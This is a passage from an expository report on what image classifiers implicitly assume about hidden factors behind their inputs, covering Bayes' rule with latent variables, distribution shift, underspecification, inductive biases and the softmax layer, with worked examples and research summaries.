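# What a classifier implicitly assumes about the hidden factors behind its inputs, and how explanation methods could reveal it

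## What does it mean for a classifier to assume a latent prior?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. Most classifiers learn from correctly labeled examples, through a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit the labels. The labels leave out most of what produced each input. A photograph labeled "mug" also depends on the camera angle, the lighting and the background. A hidden factor that helps produce the input but that the classifier never receives is called a latent variable. If it changes the input without defining the class, as the lighting does here, it is also a nuisance variable. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example in which a mammogram is labeled "cancer" or "benign" and the hospital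 that took the image is a nuisance variable.

A classifier can do well on one mix of hidden factors and badly on another, depending on what it implicitly assumes about those factors. For example, it may assume that mugs almost always stand upright. Nobody programmed that assumption explicitly, and no general method is known for extracting it. It isn't obvious what it means for a program to assume something about a quantity it never receives, but a little probability theory makes the idea precise.

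### How hidden factors enter the answer

Write x for the input, y for the label and z for all the latent variables together, including whatever settles the class. The latent prior, p(z), is the probability of each combination of hidden factors before anyone looks at the input. The likelihood, p(x|z), is the probability that hidden factors z produce input x. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of the hidden factors after one has seen the input:

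p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so people often write the rule as p(z|x) ∝ p(x|z) p(z), where ∝ means "is proportional to". To get from the hidden factors to the label, one averages over everything they might have been:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z,x) p(z|x) dz

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this integral for a latent variable that stands for the reasons behind a label. If z already holds everything that bears on the label, the input has nothing to add to it, and p(y|z,x) shrinks to p(y|z). Putting Bayes' rule into the integral then gives

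p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) p(x|z) p(z) dz / ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

No classifier can make fewer errors on average than one that picks the label with the largest p(y|x), and p(y|x) depends on p(z). Two people may agree completely on how cameras, lamps and mugs produce pictures, and on which things count as mugs, and still have to give different answers for the same picture because they disagree about how common each arrangement is.

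### Sixes and nines

A constructed example shows the size of the effect. A box holds tiles, each printed with a 6 or a 9 in a typeface where an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9. The two digits are equally common, and a fraction e of each digit's tiles lie upside down. The classifier has to name the digit from a picture of one tile.

A picture that looks like a 6 has two possible histories. Either the tile is an upright 6, which has prior probability ½(1−e), or it is an upside-down 9, which has prior probability ½e. Both would produce this very picture with certainty, so both likelihoods equal 1 and only the priors are left:

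p(6 | looks like a 6) = ½(1−e) / [½(1−e) + ½e] = 1−e

With e = 0.05, the best classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to "6" and is right 95% of the time. It can learn this from training data that doesn't record orientation, because 95 in every 100 training pictures that look like a 6 are labeled "6".

Now someone shakes the box, and e becomes 0.5. The pictures look the same, so the classifier still outputs 0.95, but its accuracy falls to 50%. No classifier could do better, because the picture no longer carries information about the digit, but this one's 95% confidence is now too high. Log loss, a common penalty for misplaced confidence, is the average of −ln of the probability a classifier gave to the true label. It is 1.52 for this classifier and 0.69 for one that always outputs 0.5. If e rises further to 0.9, the old classifier is right 10% of the time, while one built on the correct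 prior would be right 90% of the time by giving the opposite answers.

You can't notice any of this from the pictures without checking the labels. For every value of e, half of the pictures look like 6s and half of the tiles are 6s.

### When frequencies count, and when they drop out

The tiles are an extreme case of ambiguity, but milder forms are common. The standard medical example is a positive test for a rare disease. If the test errs in 1% of cases in either direction and one person in a thousand has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) extends this logic to nuisance variables. If an X-ray reveals the patient's demographic group, and the disease is more common in some groups than in others, then the group is useful evidence when the rest of the image is unclear. The paper's best classifier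 sums p(x|y,z) p(y,z) over z, where z is the nuisance variable alone, so it depends directly on the joint frequency of label and nuisance. A classifier that ignores the nuisance variable is unaffected by changes in that frequency, but it loses the evidence the variable provides.

If the input settles the matter, the frequencies drop out. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, work out an optimal classifier that makes this easy to see. Their "image" is a row of N numbers. One position, which they draw uniformly at random, holds an object whose value depends on its class, and every other position holds background noise. The optimal score for class i is

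log Σₙ exp(ψᵢₙ) + βᵢ

where ψᵢₙ measures how much better the number at position n fits an object of class i than it fits the background, and βᵢ carries the frequency and spread of the class. The sum counts all positions equally, and that equality is the uniform latent prior. Had the object sat at position n with probability wₙ, the same derivation would give log Σₙ wₙ exp(ψᵢₙ). Suppose now that one position stands out so clearly that it dominates the sum for every class. Each class then gets the same extra term, log wₙ, and since only differences between scores affect the probabilities, it cancels. The prior over positions matters in noisy images, where several places might hold the object, and hardly at all in clear ones.

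In general, if only one value of z could have produced x, then p(z|x) = 1 for that value under every prior that gives it some probability. Suppose each tile in the box has a line printed under its digit, as numbered tiles often do. A picture now determines both the digit and its orientation, so e no longer matters as long as some training tiles lay upside down. If none did, Bayes' rule applied to the training distribution yields 0/0 for an upside-down tile. Two classifiers could then both classify every training tile correctly but differ on upside-down tiles, because one that had learned to look for the line would name the digit correctly and one that had learned to ignore it would get every such tile wrong.

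Wiles and colleagues sort changes in hidden factors into three kinds, and *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes over their scheme with coloured shapes as the example:

- In a spurious correlation, the label goes together with a nuisance variable in training but not in use. If every training square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, a red heart is perfectly clear to look at, yet the training data do not settle whether colour or shape decides the label.
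- In an unseen data shift, some value of the nuisance variable never occurs in training, such as the colour blue. Wiles and colleagues require at least two other values to occur, so that the classifier has had some chance to learn that colour is irrelevant.
- In a low-data drift, the value occurs, but only a handful of times.

Under low-data drift, a rare value of a hidden factor can have much the same effect as a missing one. With unlimited data, a rare but unambiguous value would do no harm, because the training set would contain enough examples of it. With a few dozen training examples, the classifier may fit inputs with that value poorly.

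### A prior over functions

The literature also uses "prior" for whatever determines how a classifier treats upside-down tiles when it saw none in training, which can be confusing. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a post about an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, treats a model's prior as its inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture and training process makes it likelier to fit some functions than others. According to a *Summary for the Alignment Newsletter*, Christiano claims that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior in this sense, one that leads the network to generalise in ways people do not endorse. This prior is a distribution over functions, not the fraction of upside-down tiles in a box.

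Still, a classifier's inductive bias is closely tied to what it implicitly assumes about latent variables. Write f for a function from inputs to label probabilities and D for the training data. Bayes' rule for functions is P(f|D) ∝ P(D|f) P(f). Functions that fit the data equally well have the same P(D|f), so only the inductive bias, P(f), favors one over another. The favored function's answers are right only if the latent variables behave in a certain way, so the inductive bias leads to an implicit assumption about them.

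For the tiles without a line the link is even closer, because each value of e corresponds to one function, which outputs 1−e for the digit the picture resembles. A probability distribution over e is therefore also a prior over functions. Suppose the training set holds 20 tiles, all upright. A learner that began by treating every value of e as equally likely ends with an average e of 1/22 and outputs about 0.955. Given the same data, a learner whose prior carries the weight of 20 earlier tiles, half of them upside down, ends with an average of 10/40 and outputs 0.75. With more tiles, both learners converge on the true fraction, but no amount of data brings them together on a kind of input that never appears in training. Real networks seldom carry out this calculation, and their inductive biases are much harder to write down.

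### What each kind of shift holds fixed

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a classifier was trained on and the one it encounters in use. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that for any predictor one can construct a setting where it does poorly. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, likewise find no guarantee for a new environment without an assumption that relates it to the old ones. Researchers therefore assume that some part of the distribution stays the same, and three choices of that part matter most here.

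| Kind of shift | What changes | What has to stay the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The probability of each label, given the input | A clinic sees more scans of one type, but patients with identical scans are as likely to be ill as before |
| Label shift | How often each class occurs | The distribution of inputs within each class | A disease is commoner in one hospital, with the same symptoms |
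| Latent shift | How often each value of a hidden variable occurs | Every probability that is conditional on the hidden variable | A school draws its pupils from a different mix of backgrounds |

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, formally defines covariate shift and label shift. Walker, Gretton and Sahani (2023), in *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations*, give the example of predicting exam results from essays when social background affects the essays, the results and the relation between them. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) states the corresponding invariance for a hidden variable U, which is that the distribution of inputs, labels and any indirect measurements of U, given U, must be the same before and after the shift.

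Whether a change in a hidden variable U produces one of the simpler kinds of distribution shift depends on what U affects. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases. If U affects only the label, and the label produces the input, the result is label shift. If U affects only the input, and the input determines the label, the result is covariate shift. If U affects both, then p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once. The joint distribution of inputs and labels given U stays constant, but nobody can see this in the data because U is unobserved.

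The box of tiles is an example of latent shift. When shaking the box raises e from 0.05 to 0.5, p(x) and p(y) stay the same, but p(y|x) and p(x|y) both change. No sequence of covariate and label shifts can produce this change, so methods that allow only for those two kinds of shift cannot represent it. Tasche shows that any such sequence multiplies the joint probability of input and label by one factor that depends only on the input and another that depends only on the label. These factors cannot alter the odds ratio, which here is the product of the two probabilities where picture and digit agree, divided by the product of the two where they disagree. The odds ratio equals ((1−e)/e)², so it falls from 361 at e = 0.05 to 1 at e = 0.5.

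More data from the old setting does not help either. Walker and colleagues built a task on photographs in which a hidden variable governed how inputs related to labels, then changed that variable's distribution. A network trained only on the original distribution, without adapting it, predicted poorly on the new one however large its training set was.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, notes that labelled training data and unlabelled test data are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. New labels help, but they don't identify the cause. According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a change in p(y|x) can come from a changed mechanism, a shifted latent variable or a biased selection of cases. These causes have the same statistical signature but need different remedies. Choosing which kind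 of shift to guard against is therefore also an assumption.

### "Assumes" means "answers as if"

The tile classifier assumes e = 0.05 in the sense that its outputs would be right in a world where e is 0.05. It does not need to store that number or represent orientation at all. In this report, an implicit assumption is a claim about the world that would have to be true for a classifier's outputs to be right. This definition applies however the outputs arose. Sun and colleagues note that the probabilities of modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, meaning they do not match the actual rate of correct answers. A network may output 0.95 because of flaws in how it was fitted to its data, but it still implicitly assumes that one tile in twenty is upside down.

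The definition also makes the assumption independent of how the classifier computes its outputs. Schaffer and colleagues prove that a small transformer, a type of neural network, can compute their optimal classifier exactly with many different settings of its weights. With some settings, the patch that holds the object scores higher on average for the true class than the background does, and with others it scores lower. All of these settings produce the same outputs for every image, so they imply the same thing about where objects tend to be.

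The complete class theorem in decision theory gives a general basis for saying that a classifier assumes a prior. *What is value* states the theorem as the claim that any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. *Observing the Observer (I)* concludes from this theorem that observed behaviour can always be interpreted as optimal under some prior and some loss. If a suitable prior always exists, finding one reveals little about the decision-maker until something else determines the costs and the rest of the model.

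In simulations of a perceptual task, *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) finds that responses which consistently fall short can come either from the prior or from unequal penalties for errors. The prior is even harder to identify when only a choice is observed. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares people with ChatGPT, shows that a continuum of mistaken beliefs can lead to the same optimal choices between two options. In the tile example, a classifier that outputs only "6" for a picture resembling a 6 is consistent with any e below one half if both errors are equally bad, and with any e below 1/(1+k) if calling a 9 a 6 is k times as bad as the opposite error.

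Probabilities narrow this down a good deal, and they can rule assumptions out. A classifier that gave "6" a probability of 0.95 for one kind of picture and 0.9 for the other could not be right in any world where the digits are equally common, because its outputs would have to average 0.5. But even exact probabilities need not single out one story about the latents. Suppose that whoever paints the tiles sometimes means one digit and draws the other, with probability d, and that the label records the digit they meant. A picture then misleads if the tile is upside down or misdrawn, but not if it is both, since the two faults cancel. The combined rate is

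e(1−d) + d(1−e)

and the best classifier outputs one minus this rate. An output of 0.95 fixes the combined rate at 0.05 and nothing more. It fits e = 0.05 with d = 0, and it fits e = 0 with d = 0.05, and it fits both at about 0.026. It even fits a box where every tile is misdrawn and 95% of them lie upside down. If somebody knows d from another source, e follows by arithmetic.

These stories explain every picture from the old box equally well, but they imply different results if the tiles are arranged differently. Suppose the owner fixes all the tiles upright on a board. The classifier's accuracy rises from 95% to 100% if the misleading pictures came from upside-down tiles, but stays at 95% if they came from misdrawn ones.

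## Why does the training data leave the assumption open, and what fills the gap?

More pictures from the old box would not help anyone decide between upside-down and misdrawn tiles. Neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale, because a modern network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and many settings of them fit the training data about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the training distribution that the procedure did not train on. These classifiers may behave very differently when the hidden factors change, and nobody can tell from the held-out score which one the procedure has returned.

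Besides underspecification, a classifier can fail under a shift because even the best possible classifier for the training distribution has to use a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment that the image alone might not contain, so ignoring them would have made the network less accurate. If this were the only cause of failure, networks trained by the same procedure should all fail in the same way. Under underspecification, a classifier without the fault would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favors it, and repeated runs may fail differently.

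### Fifty networks and a new camera

D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies were about equally accurate, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On brightened versions the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered far more for some changes than for others. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

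The copies also disagreed about ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. On average, two copies gave different labels to 51% of these images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, since networks that are usually wrong have more ways to differ. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied significantly more than random errors would explain (p = 0.002), while their accuracies on ordinary photographs did not (p = 0.20). A larger network first trained on 300 million images was more accurate throughout, but underspecification remained. Across 30 versions, its accuracy on images with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

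The medical experiment used ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The team tested them on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training and measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. AUC varied more between networks on these images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. Their probabilities could not both be right for the new camera, so the two networks made different implicit assumptions about it, in the sense used here.

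*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information a dataset provides and the information the task requires. If birds always appear in nature and cars always in cities, for example, someone has to specify that the labels refer to the objects and not the backgrounds. To reveal such gaps, the researchers trained several networks together, with a penalty that pushed each to respond to different changes in the input. On questions about photographs, three networks gave the same answers to most training and validation examples while relying on different parts of the image. Choosing among them required extra information, such as expert knowledge or labeled data from outside the training distribution.

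### What no algorithm can guarantee

In general, no algorithm can fill this gap from the data alone, and the no-free-lunch argument shows why. For example, ten inputs that never appear in training, each with one of two labels, can be labeled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all compatible with the training data. Whatever label a learner gives to one of these inputs, it is right in exactly 512 of the 1,024 cases. Averaged over all the cases, its accuracy is 50%, and so is the accuracy of a learner that always gives the opposite answers.

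The argument depends on counting every labeling equally. Most of the 1,024 labelings have no pattern, but real labels usually do, so a learner whose bias suits the real patterns can do much better than chance. The argument shows that no learner can beat chance on unseen inputs without favoring some labelings over others.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study a learner with more to go on. It receives labeled examples from the old distribution and unlabeled examples from the new one, and the distributions may satisfy any of three conditions:

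- Covariate shift, as before, means that the probability of each label given the input stays the same.
- Under similar inputs, any two rules from some fixed class disagree about equally often on old and new inputs.
- Under a shared good rule, some rule in the class has a low error on both distributions.

Similar inputs and a shared good rule are enough for a guarantee. Let h be the rule the learner picked and h* the shared good rule. Let λ be the sum of h*'s errors on the two distributions, and let d be the largest gap, over all pairs of rules, between how often they disagree on new inputs and on old ones. On a new input, h can err only if h* errs or the two disagree. They disagree on new inputs at most d more often than on old inputs, and on an old input with two possible labels they can disagree only if one of them errs. Adding these up gives

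error on new data(h) ≤ error on old data(h) + d + λ

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, splits the bound into the same three parts. Covariate shift does not appear in the bound, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls that condition redundant when the other two conditions hold.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. In one example, points are equally spaced along a line. The old distribution uses every second point, always with label 0, and the new distribution uses the points in between, always with label 1. Each rule in the class outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 at or above it. With six points of each kind, the share of old points in any interval differs from the share of new points by at most 1/6, and a finer grid makes the difference as small as you like. Covariate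 shift holds because no point has two labels. Yet every threshold that fits the old data perfectly gets at least five of the six new points wrong.

The numbered tiles show how learning can fail when one rule fits both the old and new tiles but the inputs are not similar. Suppose every training tile lies upright with a line under its digit, and the new pictures all have the line on top. In one world, these are upside-down tiles. In another, they are upright tiles from a printer who puts the line above the digit. Both worlds have the same training data and the same unlabeled new pictures, but the right answers for the new pictures are opposite. A learner that gets a fraction a of them right in one world gets 1−a right in the other, so in at least one world it errs at least half the time. Each world has a simple rule that is right about all its tiles, old and new, but the learner cannot tell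 which world it is in. In the general versions that the survey restates, a learner's error can exceed one half with probability greater than one half.

Even a sensible use of the new inputs can make a classifier worse. One popular method gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that the learner cannot tell apart, where this reweighting helps a great deal in one and does serious harm in the other.

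Under these theorems, no algorithm succeeds on every pair of distributions that meets the stated conditions, but one can still succeed on a particular pair. The theorems also don't apply to a learner with labels from the new distribution. In the tile problem, one labeled picture with the line on top would be enough. Guarantees also remain possible under different assumptions. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) assumes that some known collection of feature maps, which are ways of summarizing an input, contains one that places new inputs near old inputs with the same label. In its example, the inputs are points in a plane, and the learner must decide whether to keep the horizontal or the vertical coordinate. If one coordinate classifies the old data badly, the old data are enough to rule it out. If both work on the old data but one leaves the new points far from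 the old ones, unlabeled new data are enough to rule that one out. If the two coordinates look symmetric, the learner needs new labels, but only a few. This approach can work even when the old and new inputs do not overlap.

Unlabeled data are useful in theory too, but the number of examples needed may be large. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, it can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabeled.

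### How a preference decides

Since the data leave several rules standing, something else has to choose. Suppose two rules fit all the tiles so far. The short rule, "go by the digit's shape", takes 10 bits to write down. The long rule, "go by the digit's shape, but turn the picture over first if the line is on top", takes 14. A common way to express a preference for simplicity is to give a rule of length L a prior probability proportional to 2^−L. The odds in favor of the short rule are then

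2⁻¹⁰ / 2⁻¹⁴ = 2⁴ = 16

If these are the only two rules, the short one starts with odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (about 94%). Even a million upright tiles with lines under them would leave those odds unchanged, because both rules predict the tiles' labels with certainty.

A million uninformative examples would leave the odds unchanged. If labels were always correct, one labeled tile with the line on top would settle the question, because it would contradict one of the rules. If 5% of labels were wrong, a label that supported the long rule would multiply the odds against that rule by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The odds would drop from 16 to 16/19, putting the long rule slightly ahead.

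The 4-bit difference also depends on the language used to write the rules. In a language with a short command for "turn the picture so that the line is at the bottom", the longer rule could become the shorter one. A neural network has no such language, but its architecture and training procedure make some functions easier to learn than others.

### Which functions networks favor

Many researchers have conjectured that neural networks favor simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) tests this on untrained networks with random weights, so that the result reflects only the architecture. It measures the complexity of a network's function by the frequencies it contains, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well its outputs compress. Common architectures produce simple functions on all three measures, but this depends on particular components, such as the ReLU, a unit that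 outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from ReLUs keep their simplicity bias at any depth and with weights of any size, while other components weaken or remove it.

That makes the bias adjustable, and the best setting depends on the task. In *Neural Redshift*, networks with a weaker simplicity bias could learn complex functions such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Adjusting the bias could also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Networks generalize better when the complexity their architecture favors matches that of the target function, but a match doesn't guarantee generalization, because two equally simple functions can give different answers on new inputs.

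Simplicity does not always predict which of two available cues a trained network will use. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) combined two cues that each sufficed to predict the label. One was a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose ten classes they merged into two groups of five. The other was an extra image channel in which a linear boundary separated the two groups perfectly. A plain fully connected network always used the linear channel, as a simplicity bias would suggest.

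Two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, used the linear channel when its pattern lay along a direction to which the untrained network was already sensitive. When the pattern lay along a direction to which the network was insensitive, they used only the photographs, although this required a much more complicated boundary and gave worse test accuracy. The team chose the noise level to make this switch clear, so the experiment shows that the switch can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens on natural data. It is still a clear counterexample to the idea that networks always learn the simplest boundary, if "simplest" means linear, because rotating the pattern can change which cue the network uses even though a linear boundary remains available.

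### When a useless feature still matters

In these experiments each cue predicted the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can also come to depend on features unrelated to the label. Its inputs combine core features, which point in opposite directions for the positive and negative classes, with background features, whose strength is a random number between 0 and 1 regardless of class. The core features alone predict the label perfectly.

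Early in training, many units come to respond to almost every example of one class and almost none of the other. A training example changes a unit's incoming weights only if the unit responds to it. Suppose the classes are equally common and a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in both. If a unit responds only to the positive class, positive examples increase its weight on that feature by an average of ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, on an arbitrary scale, and negative examples don't change it. In a linear network, every unit responds to both classes, so the average changes of +0.25 from positive examples and −0.25 from negative examples cancel. The team proves that linear networks avoid the problem because of this cancellation.

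The extra weights do little harm on the training distribution, where the network's loss approaches zero. But when the background strengths shift to between −1 and 0, they reduce the input to the units and can drive the units' output to zero, which also removes the core features' contribution. The loss then remains high even though the core features are as informative as before.

The proof covers only two-layer networks and two classes, and the evidence that feature contamination happens in large networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a network that learned from images with captions and is unusually robust to distribution shifts. The students performed about as well as their teachers on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks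 and the teachers. Spurious correlations are an unlikely explanation, since they should affect teacher and student alike, but the experiment does not show that feature contamination is the cause. In another test, the team added red borders to CIFAR-10 images without regard to their labels, and visualizations of the features a deep network learned showed evident differences in color.

### The dispute over texture and shape

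The best-known claim about what image classifiers favor comes from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. They used software to give an object of one class the surface texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock, and asked people and networks to name the result. People mostly went by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture. Many researchers concluded that such networks have a built-in texture bias.

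Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed "texture" often included colors and pieces of outline, and that it took up more of the image than the shape did because it covered the background as well as the object. The human participants chose their answers from icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

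In their own test, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed color by converting the images to gray. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

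| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling barely changes texture, so a network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. But the ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The same architecture kept 62% after modern training, so the weakness depended partly on how the network was trained.

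It is harder to say how much more shape mattered than texture, because the two were not reduced equally. By the team's measurements, the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A stronger texture filter might have caused a larger drop. The shuffle also creates artificial edges between squares, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. It is safer to compare the network with people under the same manipulation. When texture was reduced, the network with basic training lost 20% of its accuracy, against 2% for people. So the network depended more on texture than people did, even though the experiment was presented as evidence against a texture bias.

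The two designs also measure different things. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, and on a typical image texture contributes 3 points toward the right class and shape contributes 2. If either cue is removed, the other still gives the right answer, so a suppression test finds little reliance on either. If an image combines the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2, so a conflict test finds a texture preference. Both results would be correct. The conflict test helps predict behavior under a shift that makes the cues disagree, and the suppression test helps when a shift removes one of them.

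The training data also affect which features a network relies on. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different kinds of images, those trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on color and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Texture suits aerial and satellite images because fields and residential areas differ largely in their surface patterns. A preference for shape would therefore be a poor default in some applications.

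### From functions to hidden factors

All of these preferences are priors over functions, and what such a prior implies about hidden factors depends on how those factors produce inputs. If the printer always puts the line under the digit, the short rule is right about every picture only if no numbered tile is ever upside down. If the printer sometimes puts the line on top, the same rule may be right about upright tiles with the line in either position, so what has to be true of the box is different.

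Texture preference is similarly ambiguous. A network that labels a cat-shaped object with elephant skin an elephant may implicitly assume that texture defines the class, which is an assumption about p(y|z), the way hidden factors determine the label. But the same answer would be right if shape defined the class and outlines were distorted more often than surfaces. In that case the assumption is about p(z), the latent prior. One such image isn't enough to tell which assumption the network makes.

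Feature contamination comes closest to a direct statement about latent variables, because the background strengths are latent variables in the proof. The trained network performs well when those strengths are positive and can fail when they turn negative, so it behaves as if they were always positive. This dependence comes from how training updates the weights and doesn't require the network to estimate the strengths' range.

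So knowing the architecture and the training data narrows down the possible assumptions, sometimes considerably, but may not identify a single one. Although the ten retinal networks shared both, anyone who wants to know what one of them assumes about a new camera has to examine that network.

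## What does a softmax layer assume about its inputs?

A network with millions of weights is hard to examine, but nearly all neural classifiers end in the same short formula, which anyone can analyze by hand. Everything before that formula is the encoder, which turns an input x into a list of numbers r, the input's representation. The formula itself is the softmax layer. It has a list of weights w_y and a number b_y, the bias, for each class y, and it computes

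p(y|x) = exp(r·w_y + b_y) / Σₖ exp(r·wₖ + bₖ)

Here r·w_y is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes k. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Training usually adjusts the encoder and the layer together to minimize the cross-entropy loss, another name for the log loss in the tile example.

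### Bayes' rule in the last layer

*Variational Classification* (Dhuliawala, Sachan and Allen, 2023) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. It treats r as a latent variable, as if each class produced a representation r, which then produced the input. The encoder computes r, so r is not itself a hidden factor in the world, such as the orientation of a mug, though it may be related to such factors.

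Suppose the representations of class y have the density

p(r|y) = h(r) exp(r·w_y + b′_y)

where h is the same function for every class and b′_y is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by the class frequency p(y) and divides by the sum of the same product over all classes. Since h(r) appears in every term, it cancels. Writing p(y) as exp(ln p(y)) moves it into the exponent, and what remains is the softmax formula with

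b_y = b′_y + ln p(y)

So the bias encodes the class prior. If one class becomes twice as common relative to the others, its bias must rise by ln 2 (about 0.69) relative to theirs.

For example, take two equally common classes, positive and negative, and a representation r that is a single number. Suppose r follows a Gaussian with variance 1 in each class, with mean +1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. Both densities contain the factor exp(−r²/2), which belongs to h, and the remaining factors are exp(r − ½) and exp(−r − ½). The log-odds, the logarithm of the positive class's probability divided by the negative class's, are therefore 2r. At r = 0.5 the log-odds are 1, so the probability of the positive class is 1/(1+e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the positive class were three times as common as the negative, the log-odds would be 2r + ln 3, and the probability at the same r would be about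 0.89.

### Many distributions fit the same layer

Other distributions of r also give log-odds of 2r, so the layer doesn't necessarily assume Gaussians with variance 1. The two classes could be Gaussians with means of ±4 and variance 4. Or r could always be +0.5 or −0.5, with 73% of positive inputs at +0.5 and 73% of negative ones at −0.5.

The layer's outputs can be right for any distribution of r. If we draw values from that distribution and label each at random with the layer's own probabilities, the layer is right by construction. Dividing the density of r by the sum in the softmax formula then gives the h that Bayes' rule needs. Dhuliawala and colleagues state that the layer's inputs must follow distributions of a certain mathematical form, the exponential family, for its outputs to be right. Because h can be any function, that requirement restricts only how much likelier a value of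 r is under one class than under another, and not how common the value is overall.

For the same reason, the biases alone don't determine the class frequencies. If both Gaussians in the example move up by 1, to means of 2 and 0, the log-odds become 2r − 2. The two biases now differ, although the classes are still equally common.

The ratios can easily be wrong, though. Suppose the layer's probabilities were correct on its training data, but in use the representations spread out, so that the means stay at ±1 and the variance becomes 4. The correct log-odds are now r/2. At r = 0.5 the correct probability is 0.56, while the layer still outputs 0.73. The best boundary between the classes is still r = 0, so the layer picks the same labels as a corrected one would. Those labels are correct for only 69% of inputs, but the layer gives them an average probability of about 0.88.

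### Where training puts the representations

Dhuliawala and colleagues distinguish between two distributions of r within a class. The anticipated distribution is one under which the layer's outputs would be right, and the empirical distribution is the one the encoder produces. With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities, so the two distributions would agree on the ratios between classes. With limited data, they can differ greatly.

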